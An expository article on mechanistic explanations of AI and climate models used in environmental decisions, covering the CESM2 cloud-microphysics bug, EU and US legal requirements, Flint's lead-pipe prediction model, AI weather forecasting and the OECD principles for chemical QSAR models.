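# Mechanistic explanation of AI models used in environmental decisions

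## Three kinds of understanding and what counts as a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model describes the internal parts and steps that produce the model's output, in enough detail that someone can test the explanation by changing those parts. Such explanations are relevant to environmental decisions because AI models now forecast weather and floods, replace parts of climate models and predict which chemicals are toxic. Most methods for explaining these models indicate which inputs, such as temperature or rainfall, mattered to a prediction, without examining the model's internal workings. A mechanistic explanation takes more effort, and not every decision needs one.

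### Models and their parts

Physics-based models are the older tool. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, describes global climate models as computer code for equations that govern how mass and energy move through the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. The code works on a grid covering the planet. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers estimate their combined effect on each grid cell with a sub-model called a parametrization. Some parametrizations come from theory and others rely on measurements. They range from simple rules to sizeable models.

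Instead of starting from the equations, the designers of a data-driven model choose a flexible mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs match past records. Most recent data-driven models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, sums the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at each layer is the network's latent state there. In weather forecasting, as Future Earth Research School's *Data driven climate modelling* explains, the training data are decades of atmospheric variables, and the network uses the patterns in them to predict how the same variables will evolve. People often complain that these models are black boxes because nobody decides in advance what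 the numbers in the middle layers should stand for.

Explaining a model is a separate task from explaining the world. A hydrologist can understand snowmelt thoroughly without knowing how a model predicts a spring flood. The physical mechanism of the flood is warming air melting snow, which runs into a river as water, while the mechanism of the model is a series of calculations. Those calculations may include a representation of the snow, or they may produce the right river level without one, and we can't determine which from the model's accuracy alone.

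There is also more than one way to explain the model itself. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post hoc interpretation, which concerns how it behaves. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes much the same distinction, but notes that the field has never settled its vocabulary. It describes post hoc methods as working from outside a trained model, approximating the relation between input and output without exposing the internal structure. The most common post hoc method in climate science is attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. Researchers disagree about how far to trust it.

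### What a scientist can know about a model

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of understanding that scientists can have of a model, whether physics-based or AI. They define understanding as knowledge that could be the basis for an explanation.

Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs, for example its error rate on a test. It can include knowing that the model did well on data outside its training set, or that simpler models agree with it.

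Statistical understanding is knowing which inputs go with which outputs. O'Loughlin and colleagues illustrate it with neural networks that turn coarse climate data into finer local detail. An attribution method showed that one network relied most on air temperature at several heights in the coarse data to estimate air temperature near the ground in North America. That is physically sensible, which gives a scientist some reason to trust the result, but it doesn't show how the network calculated one set of temperatures from the other.

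A scientist with component-level understanding can name the part of a model that causes a success or a failure. The part might be a parametrization in a climate model, or a layer or group of layers in a neural network. O'Loughlin and colleagues see the clearest benefit when something goes wrong, because a modeller who knows which part is responsible knows what to repair. Component-level understanding also helps scientists answer questions about what the model would do if things were different. O'Loughlin and colleagues borrow a test of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt, which is that scientists find a complex model intelligible if they can foresee the general character of its behaviour without doing the exact calculation.

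Statistical and component-level understanding differ in what the scientist manipulates. A scientist who varies a model's inputs and records how the outputs respond may still not know how the model works. Component-level understanding requires intervening on the model itself, by changing one of its parts or a latent state and observing the output. Even a successful intervention may not provide a full mechanistic explanation. If a forecast fails when an engineer switches off the fourth layer, the engineer knows that the layer matters but may not know what it computes.

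### Tracing errors in climate models

Climate modellers were blaming parts long before neural networks arrived, and a case from the 1990s is O'Loughlin and colleagues' main example. Gleckler, Randall and colleagues (1995), in *Cloud-radiative effects on implied oceanic energy transports*, compared fifteen atmosphere models. Every model ran with realistic sea-surface temperatures and sea ice supplied from outside, so none of them simulated an ocean that could carry heat. The team could still work out how much heat the ocean would have to carry to balance the energy entering and leaving its surface. The calculation adds up the surplus from the South Pole northwards:

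T(φ) = 2πa² ∫ [N(φ′) − α] cos φ′ dφ′, from the South Pole to latitude φ

Here T is the northward heat transport across latitude φ, a is the radius of the Earth, and N is the average net heat flux into the sea at each latitude, weighted by how much of that latitude is ocean. Subtracting α, the global average of N, makes the transport zero at the North Pole. Observations suggest that the ocean carries more than a petawatt (10¹⁵ watts) towards the pole in each hemisphere. In many of the models, the implied transport in the Southern Hemisphere ran the wrong way, towards the equator.

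The team suspected clouds, because an earlier comparison had shown that models disagreed about how clouds affect radiation. In O'Loughlin's reconstruction, they next calculated cloud radiative forcing, the difference that clouds make to the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, from both the models and observations, and the results did not match. Many models had clouds that reflected too much sunlight at low latitudes, which left the tropical ocean with too little heat to transport south. The team then redid the transport calculation with the satellite-measured cloud effect in place of the simulated one, and in most of the models the heat now flowed towards the South Pole.

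One could object that this only manipulates input and output data, and so gives only statistical understanding. O'Loughlin and colleagues reply that the substitution isolated the clouds as the cause, and that clouds have a known physical link to heat at the sea surface. This reply is fair but limited, because the 1995 team corrected numbers after the simulations had finished. They did not put a better cloud scheme into any model and run it again, or examine how each model represented clouds.

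The diagnosis was also incomplete. Gleckler (2004), in *On the Sensitivity of Atmospheric Model Implied Ocean Heat Transport*, re-examined the problem using 17 newer simulations, correcting separately for the sunlight reaching the sea surface and the heat that evaporation removes from it. Errors in evaporation mattered about as much as errors in cloud effects. A model could therefore produce a plausible heat transport because one error offset another.

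A more recent case comes closer to testing an explanation by changing the part of the model thought to be responsible. The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), had an equilibrium climate sensitivity (the warming a model eventually reaches after carbon dioxide doubles) above 5 °C, compared with 4 °C or less in earlier versions. Present-day observations could not show whether the higher figure was wrong, but simulating an ice age could. NCAR's *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation* reports that under the conditions of about 21,000 years ago, the simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C, which is more than geological evidence or an earlier version of the model would suggest. NCAR attributed the excess to an unrealistically strong cloud feedback in the new atmosphere model, in which changes in the sunlight reflected by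 clouds amplified the cooling too much.

"Clouds" is still a broad explanation, so modellers narrowed the search by restoring the old schemes one at a time and rerunning the ice age for 100 simulated years on a coarser grid. With all the new schemes in place, the planet cooled by 9.0 °C. Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference (8.9 °C). Restoring the old cloud microphysics, the scheme for droplets and ice crystals, reduced the cooling to 6.3 °C, and restoring only the old treatment of ice formation reduced it to 5.9 °C. Both results are within the 4.4 to 6.8 °C range consistent with the geological evidence. O'Loughlin and colleagues recount that returning to the original microphysics made the model behave as expected, and that modellers then found and corrected a mistake in its particle concentrations.

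The mistake was a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Programmers had added it for an older ice scheme, and it stayed in the code when a new scheme replaced the old one, without any allowance for the crystals the new scheme produced. Clouds could gain ice but not more crystals, so the existing crystals grew too large and fell out. Removing the cap and shortening the microphysics time step from 600 to 75 seconds brought the ice-age cooling to 6.4 °C. A version of CESM2 with these changes has a climate sensitivity of about 4 °C. This explanation identifies a part of the model and most of the steps from that part to the error, and the error shrank when modellers changed the part.

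### Can anyone assign blame in a model whose parts interact?

Some philosophers doubt that diagnoses like these are possible in general. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to identify how much each sub-model contributes to a complex climate model's successes and failures. They call this ability analytic understanding. One reason is that the sub-models interact while the model runs, so the output is more than a combination of their separate results, a condition they call fuzzy modularity. Programmers also add kludges, which are inelegant patches that make the current version work but may not suit any other. Later code then comes to depend on earlier choices, including these patches. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that such practices are to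 some extent inevitable in complex simulations and tend to erode modularity.

CESM2 supports some of this. The leftover cap on ice crystals looks very much like a kludge that had outlived its purpose. Removing it on its own gave crystal counts roughly ten times higher than observed over the northern mid-latitudes, and only the shorter time step brought them down. The effects of the swaps are also not additive. Restoring the old microphysics alone, or the old ice formation alone, removed about as much of the excess cooling as restoring the whole set of old cloud schemes, so assigning each change a percentage of the excess makes no sense. Castillo Brache (2022), in *Fixing High-ECS Models*, also worries that a repair to the clouds in CESM2 and similar models might work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates. On this view, one-by-one swaps explain much of a model's behaviour,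 but not all of it.

O'Loughlin and colleagues accept fuzzy modularity. They claim only that component-level understanding comes in degrees, citing a 2021 paper by Jebeile, Lam and Räz on statistical methods and machine learning in climate science, and they do not expect anyone to explain all of a model's behaviour. In an earlier paper, O'Loughlin is more critical of Lenhard and Winsberg. They grant that modellers tracked down some errors, which is hard to reconcile with calling the task impossible. Their standard is also unclear, since a sceptic can answer any diagnosis by asking whether the clouds caused all of the error or half of it. And their evidence comes from comparisons among dozens of models from different institutions, where the knowledge needed for a diagnosis is spread across many teams. Diagnosis is more likely to succeed within one institution. NCAR scientists ran their model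 nearly 300 times to learn why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high, and they traced the main cause to the cloud components.

Partial understanding is enough to repair a model. A modeller needs to know which part to change and whether the change will hold up, but not exactly how much each part contributed to an error. The objection may be stronger for neural networks. A parametrization usually represents a real process that its designers can name, whereas the layers of an ordinary network aren't assigned to particular processes. O'Loughlin and colleagues think people can build interpretable parts into networks or discover them there, and they cite three networks as early successes.

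### A snowmelt model that attribution cannot fault

An invented example shows what looking inside a model can add. Suppose snow yields 2 mm of meltwater a day for every degree above zero until the snow runs out. If T is the temperature in degrees above zero and S is the remaining snow in millimetres of water, the true melt for the day is the smaller of 2T and S. A model trained on days when snow was plentiful learns only that melt equals 2T.

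| | A day in March | A day in May |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5 °C | 5 °C |
| Snow left, as water | 100 mm | 0 mm |
| True meltwater | 10 mm | 0 mm |
| Model output | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Credit to temperature | 10 mm | 10 mm |

The last row shows the result of an attribution method that compares the output at 5 degrees with the output at zero. This attribution is correct on both days. Temperature is the only thing the model uses, so the attribution has perfect faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. It also looks reassuring, since warmth does melt snow. But it cannot reveal the missing snow store, because the method divides credit among the model's inputs and so leaves out any quantity the model lacks.

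A second model keeps a running total of the snow, adding each snowfall, subtracting each day's melt and capping the melt at the total. In March it also outputs 10 mm. An attribution method that changes each input slightly would again attribute the output only to the day's temperature, since a little more or less snow in January makes no difference while 100 mm remain. A method that removed the whole winter's snowfall would distinguish the two models. An intervention distinguishes them directly, because only the second model has an internal number that represents the snow, and setting that number to zero makes the output zero.

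The missing store matters less if the user discovers the fault quickly. A flood forecaster who relies on the first model will discover it on the first warm day after the snow has gone. After a few seasons, the forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts with what the river did, and knows when to distrust the model. When people check forecasts every day, they can therefore rely largely on the model's record, that is, on instrumental understanding. The record is weaker support for forecasts of rare events, because it contains hardly any of them.

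A planner who asks how much meltwater a valley will supply in May 2080 cannot check the prediction against a record, because the reservoir will be built before one exists. In a warmer climate the snow may run out weeks earlier, making bare-ground days common even though the training data contain none. Such conditions are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and they can be hard to spot. A May temperature of 5 °C is unremarkable, so checking that every input lies within its usual range would not reveal the problem. Huntingford, Nicoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potential for equation discovery with AI in the climate sciences* that most AI algorithms are statistical. Even with a careful split between training and test data, they remain emulators, which may fail under conditions outside the sample, such as those brought by climate change.

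Physics-based models have the same problem. CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well, but Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, concluded from its simulation of an ice-age climate that its projected future warming was probably too large. The modellers had evidence about a climate very different from today's, and they could remove and replace parts of the model. A planner with an opaque network may lack these advantages.

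### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Philosophers have also asked whether scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model they do not understand. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks they often can. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, which means having too little outside evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the model's complexity matters much less. Without that evidence, a model can at most show how the phenomenon could come about.

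The snowmelt model partly supports Sullivan's argument. The model is a single multiplication, so anyone can read off its mechanism, but doing so is useful only to someone who already knows that snow runs out. Opening a model lets a reader compare its mechanism with the physical one, which the reader still needs to understand separately.

Whether opacity limits understanding also depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding a phenomenon requires only a well-supported model of it, a scientist can perhaps ignore the network's interior. But if it requires using the network to explain why the phenomenon occurs, someone has to know what the network does. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models that Sullivan's argument uses, and instead treats machine learning models as phenomenological models. Such models describe a regularity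 without representing the process behind it, as "2 mm per degree" does.

Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, judge a climate model's fitness for providing understanding by its representational accuracy, representational depth and graspability. Simple climate models are easier to grasp, while the most advanced ones represent the climate more accurately and in more depth. Knüsel and Baumberger think data-driven models can also provide understanding if scientists can argue from a model's coherence with background knowledge to its representational accuracy, and can reduce its complexity until they can grasp it. The first condition needs care, because a scientist who checked only the relation "2 mm per degree" would find that it coheres with what hydrologists know about melting snow and would pass the model. O'Loughlin and colleagues share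 the interest in graspability but object that some ways of probing a model are better than others, since varying its inputs does not reveal how it works.

How much this should worry a user depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that higher inductive risk, meaning a higher risk of harm from accepting a false conclusion, calls for both stronger outside validation of a model and more transparency about its interior.

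## What law and practice require of models behind environmental decisions

European law roughly follows Sullivan's view that riskier uses call for more transparency. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, imposes its heaviest duties on systems classed as high-risk. The United States has no such statute for environmental models, and an agency there can use almost any model it can defend in court. Neither EU nor US law requires anyone to work out how a trained network computes its output, although several provisions require information that would help.

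### Which environmental models the AI Act covers

A trained weather model is an AI system under the EU AI Act, whose definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the regulation). The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition give an example that falls outside the Act: machine learning that approximates cloud microphysics or turbulence within a physics-based model to speed up a forecast. The Act therefore covers a network that replaces a whole weather model but probably not one that replaces a single parametrization, although the two may be equally hard to understand.

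The Act also exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. Many climate models qualify, at least until someone sells or supplies them for planning.

Few duties apply to a system merely because it is AI. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check before sale, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include weather forecasting, flood warning or climate projection.

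Such models can still become high-risk if a company in one of the listed sectors uses them for safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. A member state must also have formally identified the operator as critical under a separate directive on resilience.

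| What the system does | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Links live water levels to lock management for road traffic, for instance when flooding threatens | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |
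| Forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals under human supervision | No |

The line between high-risk systems and others is not clear-cut. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it does not class the forecasting system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. Anomaly detection on the grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when an operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the decision.

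The regulation itself may be broader than the draft. Its definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The July amendment, made after the draft, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A water company could plausibly argue either way about a river forecast that helps it decide when to shut an intake. The examples don't settle the question, because the European Commission describes them as neither exhaustive nor final.

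Classification therefore depends on the intended use. If a designated water company buys a river-flow model, the model probably counts as a safety component if its output opens a spillway gate automatically, but probably doesn't if the output appears on a screen beside three other forecasts. How well anyone understands the network doesn't affect the classification. A flood model could also count as high-risk under another entry in Annex III, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, if it determined which streets rescue crews reach first.

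None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation took effect a week earlier and moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

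### What the Act requires providers to explain

The main duty is to inform the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical features that provide information relevant to explaining its output.

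Most of this is instrumental understanding. A provider who includes an attribution tool has to describe it, which adds some statistical understanding, but the requirement holds only "where applicable", so a system may have no such tool. For the snowmelt model that does not account for remaining snow, good instructions would give its average error and warn that the developers never tested it on bare ground. But someone has to think of bare ground to write that warning, and a developer who has not looked inside the model, or tried it on a day in May, may not know there is anything to disclose.

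Regulators can see more of a model than deployers can. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to cover the system's general logic, architecture, main design choices and the relevance of its parameters. Article 74 allows market surveillance authorities to demand source code, but only when they need it to judge compliance and when tests and documents have proved insufficient. These provisions come closest to requiring an explanation of a model's internal workings, but a provider can describe every layer of a network without knowing what the network learned to represent there. Source code alone adds little, because the network's behaviour depends on its trained weights.

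People affected by a decision have a narrower right to an explanation, and in this field they often have none. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article exempts systems under point 2 of Annex III, so a household that loses its water because an AI safety component shut a valve has no right to an explanation under it. The household would have one if an emergency dispatch system had ranked its street last and the other conditions were met, but the explanation would not have to cover the network's calculations.

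### How US agencies and courts judge a model

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was advising its staff on models well before neural networks became common in the field. Its nonbinding *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) recommends peer review, data quality planning, comparison with observations, and sensitivity and uncertainty analysis. It advises evaluators to ask whether the science behind the model is sound, whether the data support the choice of model, how closely the model approximates the real system, and how well it performs its task.

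The guidance distinguishes empirical models, whose structure comes from relationships observed in data, from mechanistic models, whose structure represents physical, chemical or biological processes. "Mechanistic" here describes what a model contains, not a person's explanation of it. EPA notes that mechanistic models are, in theory, useful outside the range of the data used to build them, and that empirical models may describe trends well without being relevant to the mechanism. A neural network would ordinarily count as empirical. But an analyst who showed that it had learned to track a physical store such as snow would have a reason to treat it as partly mechanistic, which would bear on whether it can extrapolate.

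The amount of evaluation a model needs depends on its use. EPA's *Model Evaluation* relays an expert panel's advice that the plan for evaluating a model should suit its regulatory application, taking into account its scientific complexity, the precedent it might set and the projected effects of the decision. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also recommend judging a model in the context of each application, because fully evaluating it for every purpose is often not feasible.

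EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models*, a binding part of federal regulations, names preferred models for predicting how pollution spreads. If none of them suits the case, an applicant can propose another, but has to show, among other things, that it applies to the problem on a theoretical basis and, separately, that it performs well. A developer probably could not meet the theoretical condition for an opaque network without some evidence of what the network represents. The OECD's principles for predictive models of chemicals include a similar but softer request for a mechanistic interpretation.

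When someone challenges an agency's action, a court can set it aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, or similar provisions in the Clean Air Act, if it is arbitrary and capricious. Judges generally defer to agencies on technical predictions, but only within limits. The Supreme Court held in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

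In May 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, a dispute over model projections that EPA had used to set emission limits. North-eastern states had complained that nitrogen oxides from upwind power plants were adding to their ozone, and EPA agreed and set limits. To set them, it had to estimate how much fuel the plants in each state would burn in 2007. It applied growth rates from the Integrated Planning Model, a simulation of the electricity industry, to fuel use in the mid-1990s. Power companies and several states objected to the results.

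The court accepted that EPA could use a predictive model, provided that it explained the assumptions and methods and offered a "complete analytic defense" when someone challenged them. EPA had not done this for its growth rates. By 1998, power plants in Michigan and West Virginia were already burning more fuel than EPA had projected for 2007, and the agency had not dealt with the discrepancy. The judges upheld most of the rule but sent the growth rates back to EPA. The agency kept its numbers and wrote a fuller justification, which the same court accepted in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2004).

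The court wanted reasons, and it accepted the same figures once EPA explained them better. It did not examine the model's equations or ask which part had produced the odd projections for Michigan. EPA could defend those projections by discussing the model's assumptions, because people had chosen them and could say why. An agency that relied on a neural network could describe its training data and test results, but might have little explanation if a challenger found a region where the forecasts were plainly wrong. Understanding the network's components would help explain such errors, though the case does not require it.

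A court can reject a model that does not fit the case, even if it performs well elsewhere. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court rejected EPA's use of a generic air-dispersion model for methylene diphenyl diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane. The model treated the substance as a gas, although it is not one at ordinary temperatures. The court required a rational relationship between a model and the known behaviour of the pollutant. A challenger could use that test against a network without examining its internal workings, by showing that its outputs contradict known chemistry.

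In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which added testing and disclosure duties for federal agencies that use AI. It defines AI as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A model that largely determined where an agency allowed a hazardous plant might qualify. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. The memorandum does not require agencies to explain a model's internal workings.

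The May 2025 executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* is more relevant to a model's internal workings. It directs agencies to publish the models behind influential scientific information, including source code where applicable. Publishing a neural network helps outsiders only if the agency includes the trained weights. Outside researchers could then attempt a mechanistic study, which the agency has no duty to perform.

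A separate statute, the National Environmental Policy Act, governs environmental reviews of projects such as roads and pipelines. Its 2023 amendments require agencies to use reliable data and ensure the scientific integrity of their analysis. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 told agencies to use technology as much as possible to speed up reviews and permits, but it set no standard for explaining a model. The Supreme Court then reinforced deference to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), holding that courts should give them substantial latitude over the scope and detail of these reviews.

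### Lead pipes in Flint

Whether people use a model depends on more than legal requirements. The city of Flint, Michigan, abandoned an accurate model for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy.

In 2014 Flint began drawing its water from the Flint River without treating it to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes entered the supply. The city then had to replace the service lines, the pipes that connect each home to the main. Nobody knew which lines were lead, because the city's records were incomplete and often wrong, and digging up a copper pipe wasted money that could have replaced a lead one.

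In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe the system they built to choose where to dig. It estimated the probability of a hazardous pipe at each address from inputs such as the property's age, value and location, and old city records. Its core was a set of boosted decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and a second statistical model accounted for similarities among neighbouring homes. Crews inspected some addresses mainly to learn from them. Every dig tested a prediction, and the team retrained the model as results came in.

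The journalist Alexis Madrigal (2019), in *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*, compared the results before and after the city stopped using the model to choose homes. By the end of 2017, crews had dug at 8,833 homes and found pipes to replace at 6,228 (about 70 per cent). In 2018 a national engineering firm, AECOM, took over management of the programme, and crews began going through neighbourhoods block by block instead. By mid-December they had dug at 10,531 properties and found lead pipes to replace at 1,567 (about 15 per cent).

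The drop from 70 to 15 per cent overstates what the model contributed. Crews had already replaced many of the pipes most likely to be lead by 2018, so any method would have had a lower success rate that year. But the drop is too large to be explained by the shrinking supply of lead pipes alone. The model still gave high probabilities to homes that crews had not reached, while they were digging in areas where it predicted almost no lead.

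City officials had political reasons for the change. They had already told residents that the water was safe, and residents then saw crews dig at a neighbour's house and skip theirs. Inspecting every house looked fairer, and it let each household know for certain whether its pipe was lead, while the model gave only a probability. A 2019 legal settlement with residents' groups and the Natural Resources Defense Council brought the model back to set priorities. Its later success rate would not be comparable with the 2017 rate either, because fewer lead pipes remained to be found.

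A mechanistic explanation probably would not have kept the model in use. A resident whose house the crews skipped might have wanted to know that it was built in 1975 and that digs nearby had found copper, but an attribution method could supply that kind of statistical understanding. An engineer could check the model's overall reliability by digging. The remaining objection was about who bears the risk of a mistake, and explaining the decision trees doesn't answer it.

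Water systems had to complete a first inventory of their pipes by October 2024. EPA's 2022 guidance treats predictive models as a possible way to identify pipe materials, subject to state approval. To catch mistakes, EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*, issued in October 2024, require utilities to visually inspect a random sample of the pipes they classed as non-lead on weaker evidence, checking each sampled pipe at two or more points.

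Random sampling can show that a model's error rate is probably low without anyone examining how the model works. If a utility inspects 380 randomly chosen pipes that its model classed as non-lead and finds no lead, it can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred pipes in that group is lead. This is because, if the true share of lead pipes were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.8 per cent. The method works because the pipes are already in the ground and stay as they are, so it cannot be used to check a model's predictions about rivers in 2080, which no one can sample yet.

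### Weather agencies and their AI forecasts

Weather forecasters can check a model against new observations every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services, tested AI this way before adopting it. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF ran Pangu-Weather, a neural network from the Chinese company Huawei, under conditions resembling daily operations and compared it with ECMWF's physics-based model. The two models had comparable scores on standard measures of accuracy. The team also found weaknesses in Pangu-Weather that a single score would not reveal, including forecasts that were too smooth and hurricanes that were too weak.

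ECMWF built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and made it operational in February 2025. It reported that AIFS outperformed its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. An ensemble version, which runs many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July. ECMWF still runs the physics-based model, and AIFS depends on it for an estimate of the atmosphere's initial state. A national weather service can therefore compare the two forecasts each day and use the physics-based one if the network produces strange results.

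The US National Hurricane Center similarly began working with Google DeepMind in 2025, the first Atlantic season in which its forecasters had the company's experimental cyclone model beside their usual guidance. After the season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami compared the models' errors in predicting storm position. Five days ahead, the DeepMind model had an average error of 165 nautical miles, and the main US physics-based model had one of 360. One season contains few storms, so the exact gap may not last, but it was large enough to get forecasters' attention.

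Forecasters were already using the model during the 2025 hurricane season. In October, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, the forecaster Philippe Papin pointed out that about 40 of the model's 50 ensemble members predicted a Category 5 storm, the highest category. Melissa did reach Category 5. Papin based his reasoning on how many simulations agreed, the model's performance in earlier storms, other guidance and observations, none of which required knowing how the network represented a hurricane.

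Some researchers think that this is not enough. In a 2026 call for conference papers, the conveners of EGU's *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science* wrote that the opacity of many models creates problems for scientific credibility, operational use and trust, and that current explanation methods are often limited in how well they scale and how much they explain in weather and climate problems. The adoption of AIFS suggests that opacity does not prevent operational use when a model's track record is good. Opacity may still matter in cases that the track record barely covers, such as record-breaking extremes, on which AI models have done worse than physics-based ones.

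Interviews give a more detailed picture of what forecasters want to know. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two new tools. One was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that gave the probability of severe hail, and the other was a neural network that classified storm structure. The interviewers asked how the forecasters' trust depended on the tool's technique, training, inputs, performance and developers, and on being able to interact with its output.

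The forecasters decided gradually whether to trust a tool, as they learned about it and used it. Most of the information that the interviewers asked about is instrumental or statistical, and a developer could provide it without examining the model's latent states. The interviews could not show whether forecasters would value a mechanistic explanation, because nobody offered them one. Interviews with sixteen people about hail and storm structure are also a limited guide to what someone would want from a global model such as AIFS, whose errors may start a continent away.

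## Chemical hazard models and the rule that asks for a mechanistic interpretation

Since 2004, chemical regulators have had a written rule about quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict a property of a chemical, such as how toxic it is to fish or how long it persists in soil, from its molecular structure. Under this rule, developers who want a regulator to consider a QSAR should supply "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". In practice, this means explaining the chemistry and biology behind the predictions, but not necessarily how the model computes them.

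### How regulators use QSARs

QSARs are based on the idea that chemicals with similar structures behave similarly, so modellers can extend test results to untested chemicals. A typical QSAR describes each molecule with a few numbers, called descriptors, such as its size or how readily it dissolves in fat. An equation fitted to past tests turns these numbers into a prediction. Other models search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm, called structural alerts. Modellers began using neural networks in the early 1990s (Belfield, Cronin and colleagues, 2023, *Guidance for good practice in the application of machine learning*), and machine learning has become more common in the field over the past decade.

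REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to provide data on their hazards. A company can sometimes submit a QSAR prediction instead of an animal test. Belfield and colleagues explain that the prediction should provide the same information as the test it replaces, and that someone has to show that the model is scientifically valid. Assessors judge validity against five principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment*, the OECD is interested in QSARs because they could spare animals, make testing cheaper and strengthen regulation.

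Companies document their predictions in standard formats. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, helped develop formats for describing the model, its prediction for one substance and what that prediction means for the regulatory decision. CADASTER, an EU research project, points out that the model format records how a QSAR meets the OECD principles but not whether the QSAR is valid, which the regulator decides.

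Many QSARs never replace a test. Regulators and companies also use them to screen large inventories and pick out the chemicals to examine first.

### Five principles and a qualifier

The principles began at an industry workshop in Setúbal, Portugal, in 2002. One of the six proposed there was that a QSAR should "ideally, have a mechanistic basis". An OECD expert group then tried the proposals out in eleven case studies and reworded them, and member countries agreed the result in November 2004. According to the OECD, a model put forward for regulatory use should come with:

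1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts and how laboratories measure that property
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the chemicals for which its predictions are reliable
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its own data, how robust it is and how well it predicts new cases
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

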